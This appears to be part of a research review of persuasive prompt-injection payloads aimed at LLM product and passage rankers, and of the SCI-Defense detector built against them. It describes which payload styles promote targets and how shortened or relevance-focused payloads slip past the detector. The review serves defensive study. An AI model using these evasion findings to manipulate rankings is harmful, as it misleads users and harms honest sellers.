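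Opus's drop from 54 to 8 per cent is too large to dismiss as chance. Sonnet's drop is less certain, with a p-value of 0.031 before correcting for multiple comparisons. For both models, the 50 trials reused one question, one set of documents and one wording of the instruction, so they measure how consistently a model reacts to that material, not how often injections would backfire on other products or pages.

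### What passage-ranking tests could miss

Paeng's study had no retrieval or reranking stage and did not use MS MARCO. The model received all 40 documents at once and named products instead of ranking the documents. The study therefore does not show what would happen in a full pipeline. A reranker might drop the altered review before it reached Opus, leaving only the other three documents to support the target. Or the reranker might respond to the injection by lowering either that review alone or every passage about the same product.

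The main passage-ranking experiments were poorly suited to detecting backfire. In the choice tests by Yin and colleagues, and in the earlier tests they repeated, the target passage had already lost on clean text, so a model that ignores the injected instruction and a model that penalises it both score zero. In the full-ranking test, only irrelevant passages carried injected instructions, so backfire would have raised nDCG. Most models' scores fell sharply instead, but none of them was a Claude model.

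A direct test would add the instruction to a passage that the model ranks first on clean text, and compare the result with that of adding harmless text of the same length. It could include other passages on the same subject to see whether they fall too. As of early December 2026, no such test appears to have been published for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or newer models.

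## May to October 2026: reasoning and review payloads on MS MARCO

Most of the evidence on reasoning and review payloads comes from product lists. The main exception is *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector for persuasive payloads and tests it on MS MARCO passages as well as Amazon listings. Three of the four researchers, Haibo Jin, Huimin Zeng and Haohan Wang, also wrote the February paper on CORE, which introduced these payloads. Because the same team designed both the main attacks and the defence, the detector's results on other kinds of payload are a better guide to how well it generalises.

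### Two versions with different results

For the first version, in May 2026, Yu and colleagues used 600 listings from six ProductBench categories and 600 MS MARCO passages on six subjects, including health, law and history. They tested each text with a string, a reasoning payload and a review payload, and reported that the detector never flagged an unaltered text.

There were reasons to doubt that result. The researchers' first cut-off flagged about 85 per cent of honest car-product listings, and they adjusted the settings until the false alarms disappeared. Car products were also one of the six test categories. In a smaller test in the same paper, the complete detector had a false-positive rate of 2 per cent on 50 car-product listings.

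The October revision is more careful, keeping validation data separate from test data and using whole lists of candidates instead of single texts. The test set has 480 Amazon queries and 96 MS MARCO queries, usually with ten candidates each, and GPT-4o-mini ranks them. Yu and colleagues fixed the detector's cut-offs before the test and measured false alarms on 5,754 honest texts.

### How often the payloads worked

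With unaltered text, GPT-4o-mini ranked the target in its top three for 16.5 per cent of the October queries. The rate rose to 47.0 per cent with a reasoning payload and 66.7 per cent with a review payload. These figures combine both collections, and Yu and colleagues do not report the rates for MS MARCO alone.

The targets' initial rankings differed greatly between the two datasets, which the combined figures don't show. Unaltered targets reached the top three for 7.1 per cent of Amazon queries but 63.5 per cent (61 of 96) of MS MARCO queries. The MS MARCO rate is more than twice the rate expected by chance, so those targets were either better than most of their rivals or in an input position that the model tended to rank higher.

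That left 35 MS MARCO targets outside the top three. Each received both payloads, and 30 of the 70 attempts at promotion succeeded (43 per cent). The paper does not report how many of the 30 used the reasoning payload and how many used the review payload. Either could account for nearly all of them, so the results do not show which works better on MS MARCO.

The published totals allow a rough comparison with Amazon. If the payloads never pushed a target out of the top three, they promoted Amazon targets about 435 times in 892 chances, or 49 per cent. The MS MARCO rate of 43 per cent comes from only 35 passages, so the gap means little. The payloads therefore seem to work about as well on web passages as on products when the target has room to rise. Jin and colleagues had also found similar rates for the two in their small MS MARCO test.

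On the same assumption, review payloads beat reasoning payloads on Amazon by at least 17 percentage points, because the overall gap is 113 queries and MS MARCO could have contributed at most 30 of them.

### How the detector works

The October detector applies three checks to each candidate and flags it if any score exceeds its cut-off. The first is perplexity, which catches strings that look nothing like normal writing. The second uses a language model to score the text on five persuasion devices. The third flags text that matches the query suspiciously well. The software then demotes every flagged candidate, which in the May version meant moving it to the bottom of the list.

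The persuasion score is the most important of the three because it does not depend on finding a command. It measures signs that the text was written to win a comparison. The guards that Yin and colleagues tested mostly missed reasoning and review payloads, which contain few of the usual signs of an injection.

The May version used four devices and combined their scores, each between 0 and 1, as follows:

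$$S = 0.30A + 0.25N + 0.25C + 0.20T$$

*A* stands for appeals to authority, such as certifications and expert endorsements. *N* measures how much the text leads the reader to a conclusion instead of describing something. *C* stands for claims to beat competitors, and *T* for claims of urgency or newness.

Suppose the refrigerator listing contains a review payload that scores 0.2 for authority, 0.8 for leading the reader, 0.9 for comparison and 0.1 for urgency. The weighted total is 0.06 + 0.20 + 0.225 + 0.02 = 0.505, just below the cut-off of 0.55. Because a high score for *N* or *C* is suspicious by itself, the software multiplied the total by a boost factor when either was high. Here a factor of 1.09 would be enough to flag the listing.

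The May version also adjusted this score according to how closely a candidate resembled the others, because payloads tend to reuse words from competing candidates. But legitimate products in the same category also resemble one another. On its own, the similarity measure flagged 74 per cent of legitimate listings, and it isn't one of the three checks in the October version.

Its replacement, the relevance check, caught only 0.3 per cent of the reasoning payloads and 0.2 per cent of the reviews, and the other checks had already caught all of those. Perplexity caught 0.9 and 2.1 per cent. The persuasion score alone caught 89.6 and 96.2 per cent, the same as the complete detector.

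### Why the detector misses more on MS MARCO

The table shows recall, the percentage of altered texts that the detector flagged, in both versions of the study.

| Collection | Reasoning, May | Review, May | Reasoning, October | Review, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95.2 | 83.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| MS MARCO | 78.5 | 0.8 | 50.0 | 77.1 |

In October, the detector missed 12 of 480 reasoning payloads on Amazon and 48 of 96 on MS MARCO. It caught every review payload on Amazon but missed 22 of 96 on MS MARCO.

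In the May version, Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to the web passages, which lack the appeals to authority and competitive claims found in product listings. They also suggest that review payloads are less effective when people are looking for information.

The first part of this explanation is incomplete. The detector scores the passage and the payload together, and the payload contains persuasive language of its own. MS MARCO passages are short, so a long payload makes up most of the combined text. A plain passage around it should therefore make little difference, unless payloads about factual questions are themselves less persuasive, which is possible because such questions leave less to argue about.

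In the May version, the detector caught most reasoning payloads on MS MARCO but almost no review payloads, whereas the October detector caught more review payloads than reasoning payloads. A fixed difference between the two styles cannot explain both results. The detector, the passages and the test procedure all changed between versions, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't measure progress.

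The October data give little support to the suggestion that the payloads are less effective on web passages, since the promotion rates were roughly 43 and 49 per cent. However, the MS MARCO rate covers both payloads, so it could hide a weakness specific to the review payload.

A different explanation is that the detector was built for products. The October scoring instructions describe persuasion in terms of products, so the model may score the same kind of argument lower in a web passage. The scores still separate altered from honest web passages well, with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.998, so the signs of persuasion are present on MS MARCO. However, many altered passages score below the cut-off.

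A lower cut-off for web passages would catch more of the altered ones, but how many more depends on where the AUC falls in that range. If the scores of unaltered and altered texts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.998 would allow a recall of about 97 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1.2 per cent. An AUC of 0.96 would allow only about 59 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent that the detector achieved on reasoning payloads. Changing the cut-off might therefore catch most of the missed passages for one payload but few for the other. A fuller test would also use scoring instructions reworded for passages and a cut-off set on separate web data.

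### Payloads of ordinary length

CORE payloads are long, so Yu and colleagues checked how much of the detector's success depends on their length. They compared it with a detector that measures only length. They also made three versions of the payloads with controlled length and ran 480 trials of each. The first keeps the altered listing at its original length, the second matches the usual length for its category, and the third also matches the category's usual length but puts the payload first.

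The first column of figures below shows the percentage of altered Amazon listings that SCI-Defense flagged. The other columns show the percentage of targets that still reached the top three with each detector in place. The last column uses a stricter persuasion cut-off, 0.45 instead of 0.55.

| Payload | Flagged by SCI-Defense | Top three, length detector | Top three, SCI-Defense | Top three, stricter SCI-Defense |
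|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CORE payloads | 97.5 (reasoning), 100.0 (review) | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Original length kept | 14.4 | 18.1 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| Category length | 6.5 | 19.0 | 18.5 | 14.2 |
| Category length, payload first | 17.7 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 5.4 |

Measuring length was nearly enough to counter the original payloads. It cut the share of targets in the top three to 5.4 per cent, below the 7.1 per cent for unaltered listings. This can happen because demotion also removes targets from the top three that would have ranked there without a payload.

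SCI-Defense missed more than four-fifths of the payloads once their length was normal. Its persuasion score flagged only 1.5 per cent of those with category length, and perplexity accounted for most of the other detections. The high recall on Amazon is therefore good evidence that SCI-Defense detects long CORE payloads, but not that it detects shorter persuasive text.

The controlled payloads were also much weaker. A length detector has little to detect in them, so their rates of 17.5 to 19.0 per cent should be close to what they would achieve with no defence. They are more than twice the unaltered rate, but far below the roughly 50 per cent that the Amazon totals imply for the original payloads. This suggests that much of CORE's success, which Jin and colleagues measured without a length control, depended on adding a lot of text. Length may not be the only cause, because a shorter payload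 also has room for fewer arguments and comparisons.

The stricter cut-off helped, especially with the payload at the start, but it would probably flag more listings from honest sellers. In the May version, most honest car-product listings scored between 0.30 and 0.50, so a cut-off of 0.45 would have fallen within their normal range.

### Facts, lists and strings

Yu and colleagues also tested six payloads that were not based on CORE. GPT-4o-mini wrote them without information about the defence or the other candidates. The table shows the percentage that the detector flagged in each version of the study, which used 30 car products in May and 120 trials in October.

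| Added text | May | October |
|---|---|---|
| Invented certifications and endorsements | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Invented ratings and popularity | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Inflated technical specifications | 0.0 | 30.8 |
| A mild mixture of several devices | 6.7 | 25.8 |
| Repeated search terms | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Long lists of uses | 3.3 | 0.8 |

The October detector caught every payload that relied on authority or popularity, but missed most of those that made a product look relevant instead of praising it. A list of uses, for example, doesn't claim that the product is better than a rival, so a persuasion score has almost nothing to measure. The relevance check made a difference only for repeated search terms, where it caught 20 of 120 that the other checks had missed.

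A missed payload matters only if it changes the ranking, and the May results leave it unclear whether these payloads did. With five of the six payloads, exactly 7 of the 30 targets ranked in the top three. Such different texts are unlikely to have had identical effects, so the same seven products may have ranked well regardless of the payload.

The detector also did badly on StealthRank's optimised text, catching between 8 and 40 per cent of 1,776 released payloads, depending on the model used to write them. The persuasion score caught none. This may matter less in practice, because StealthRank almost never succeeded in the shopping pipeline of Yin and colleagues.

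Another test used nine published styles for rewriting a page to make it more visible in AI search. Yu and colleagues decided which styles counted as manipulation before seeing any results. With the detector in place, 6.0 per cent of 2,400 manipulative rewrites reached the top three, slightly below the rate for unaltered Amazon listings. This is better evidence that the detector generalises than the CORE results are, because other researchers designed the styles.

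### Rewriting or shortening the text

An operator can also try to weaken a payload without identifying it, by having a language model paraphrase every candidate passage or by cutting off the ends of long ones. The May version reports zero recall for paraphrasing. Recall suits a detector better than a rewriting step, because rewriting can weaken a payload without flagging it.

A second test in May measured how often each method kept altered listings out of the top three. A neutral paraphrase blocked 50 per cent of reasoning payloads and 33 per cent of review payloads. A three-sentence summary blocked 75 per cent of reasoning payloads and 67 per cent of review payloads, and the detector blocked all payloads of both types. Telling the model what the attacks looked like did no better than asking for a neutral paraphrase.

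The test used 30 listings, but 75 per cent of 30 is 22.5, so these percentages must come from a smaller group, probably the attacks that had worked before the rewriting. There may have been only a handful of those, so the detector's advantage over a short summary is uncertain.

For the October revision, Yu and colleagues compared the detector with paraphrasing and truncation only on Amazon, so there is no evidence about how well paraphrasing or truncation would protect MS MARCO passages. CORE puts its payload at the end of a listing, where truncation can most easily remove it. The length-controlled payloads at the start of a listing were nearly as effective as those at the end, and cutting off the end would not remove them. An operator truncating short passages would also have to choose a length limit that doesn't remove the answers.

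The researchers also tried to recover the original text from 30 altered car listings. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, truncation guided by perplexity scored 0.99 for string payloads but only 0.64 for reasoning and 0.68 for reviews, which read too much like the surrounding text for perplexity to show where they begin. A language model told to extract the original wording scored 0.88 for reasoning and 0.90 for reviews.

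### The cost to honest pages

The October detector flagged 1.2 per cent of honest texts, or about 69 of 5,754. For a list of ten honest candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.012)^{10} = 0.114$$

or about 11 per cent, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because products in the same category use similar language. If the false alarms were concentrated in a few lists, fewer searches would be affected, but some kinds of seller would suffer much more than others. Even if every false alarm had occurred in a different list, the share of affected lists could not have exceeded 12 per cent.

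Whether this matters to the reader depends on which candidate the detector demotes. In the egg example, moving the refrigerator listing to the bottom changes nothing, because it belongs there. Moving the best answer to the bottom lowers nDCG@3 slightly more than an attacker would by getting the refrigerator listing to the top.

As with the guards in the shopping pipeline, false alarms would outnumber true ones if attacks were rare. If one candidate in a thousand contained a payload, the ratio would be about 12 to 1.

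Some honest pages are more likely than others to cause false alarms. In May, the early false alarms came from ordinary claims in car-product listings, such as that a part was better than the manufacturer's own. Similar problems are likely in collections like Touché-2020, where the documents are arguments meant to lead the reader to a conclusion. The 1.2 per cent rate comes from Amazon and MS MARCO and may not hold for such text.

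A competitor might also exploit demotion, as they might the backfire that Paeng found, by posting an obviously promotional review on a rival's listing. If the detector scores customer reviews as part of the listing, that one review could get the whole listing demoted. Yu and colleagues did not test this.

### Do reasoning or review payloads work better?

Three studies have now tested both payloads, and each study reports a measure based on the top three positions. The table shows the percentage of targets that reached the top three. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for BM25 and the second is for the dense retriever.

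| Study and model | Data and test | Starting position | Measure | Reasoning | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, GPT-4o | Home & Kitchen products, frozen-context | Last of ten | Ranked in top three | 87.0 | 85.0 |
| Jin and colleagues, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Same | Last of ten | Ranked in top three | 84.0 | 89.5 |
| Jin and colleagues, Claude-4 | Same | Last of ten | Ranked in top three | 90.0 | 89.0 |
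| Jin and colleagues, Grok-3 | Same | Last of ten | Ranked in top three | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| Yin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | ESCI products, frozen-context | Tenth | Among three recommendations | 44.5 / 54.5 | 51.5 / 58.5 |
| Yin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | ESCI products, end-to-end | Tenth | Among three recommendations | 48.0 / 59.0 | 46.5 / 47.0 |
| Yin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | ESCI products, frozen-context | Sixth | Among three recommendations | 57.0 / 55.0 | 60.0 / 56.0 |
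| Yin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | ESCI products, end-to-end | Sixth | Among three recommendations | 63.5 / 75.5 | 65.0 / 67.5 |
| Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 480 Amazon and 96 MS MARCO queries, fixed candidates | In top three for 16.5% of queries | Ranked in top three | 47.0 | 66.7 |

Reviews lead in some rows and reasoning in others, but several of the gaps are too small to interpret. With GPT-4o, for example, reasoning's two-point lead in Home & Kitchen is four products out of 200.

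The larger gaps between reasoning and review payloads depend on the test. For tenth-place targets in the frozen-context test, reviews led by 7 points with BM25's candidates and 4 points with the dense retriever's. In the full pipeline, reasoning led by 1.5 points with BM25 and 12 points with the dense retriever. Both tests used the same payloads, but the reasoning payloads repeated the query, which helped them get through retrieval. A step-by-step argument doesn't have to include that repetition.

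The 19.7-point lead for reviews with GPT-4o-mini is the widest in the table. It could reflect a bias in that model toward reviews, but it could also come from the particular payloads. Jin and colleagues had each target model write and revise the payloads used against it, while Yin and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to write theirs. If a model writes convincing reviews but weak arguments, reviews will look like the stronger style. To separate the effect of the style from that of the model that wrote the payloads, researchers would need to test the same set on several rankers, with matched length and the same starting positions.

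Whether reasoning or review payloads work better can also depend on the operator's filter. The perplexity filter in the CORE study stopped far more reasoning payloads than reviews, while the October version of SCI-Defense stopped more reviews than reasoning payloads on MS MARCO.
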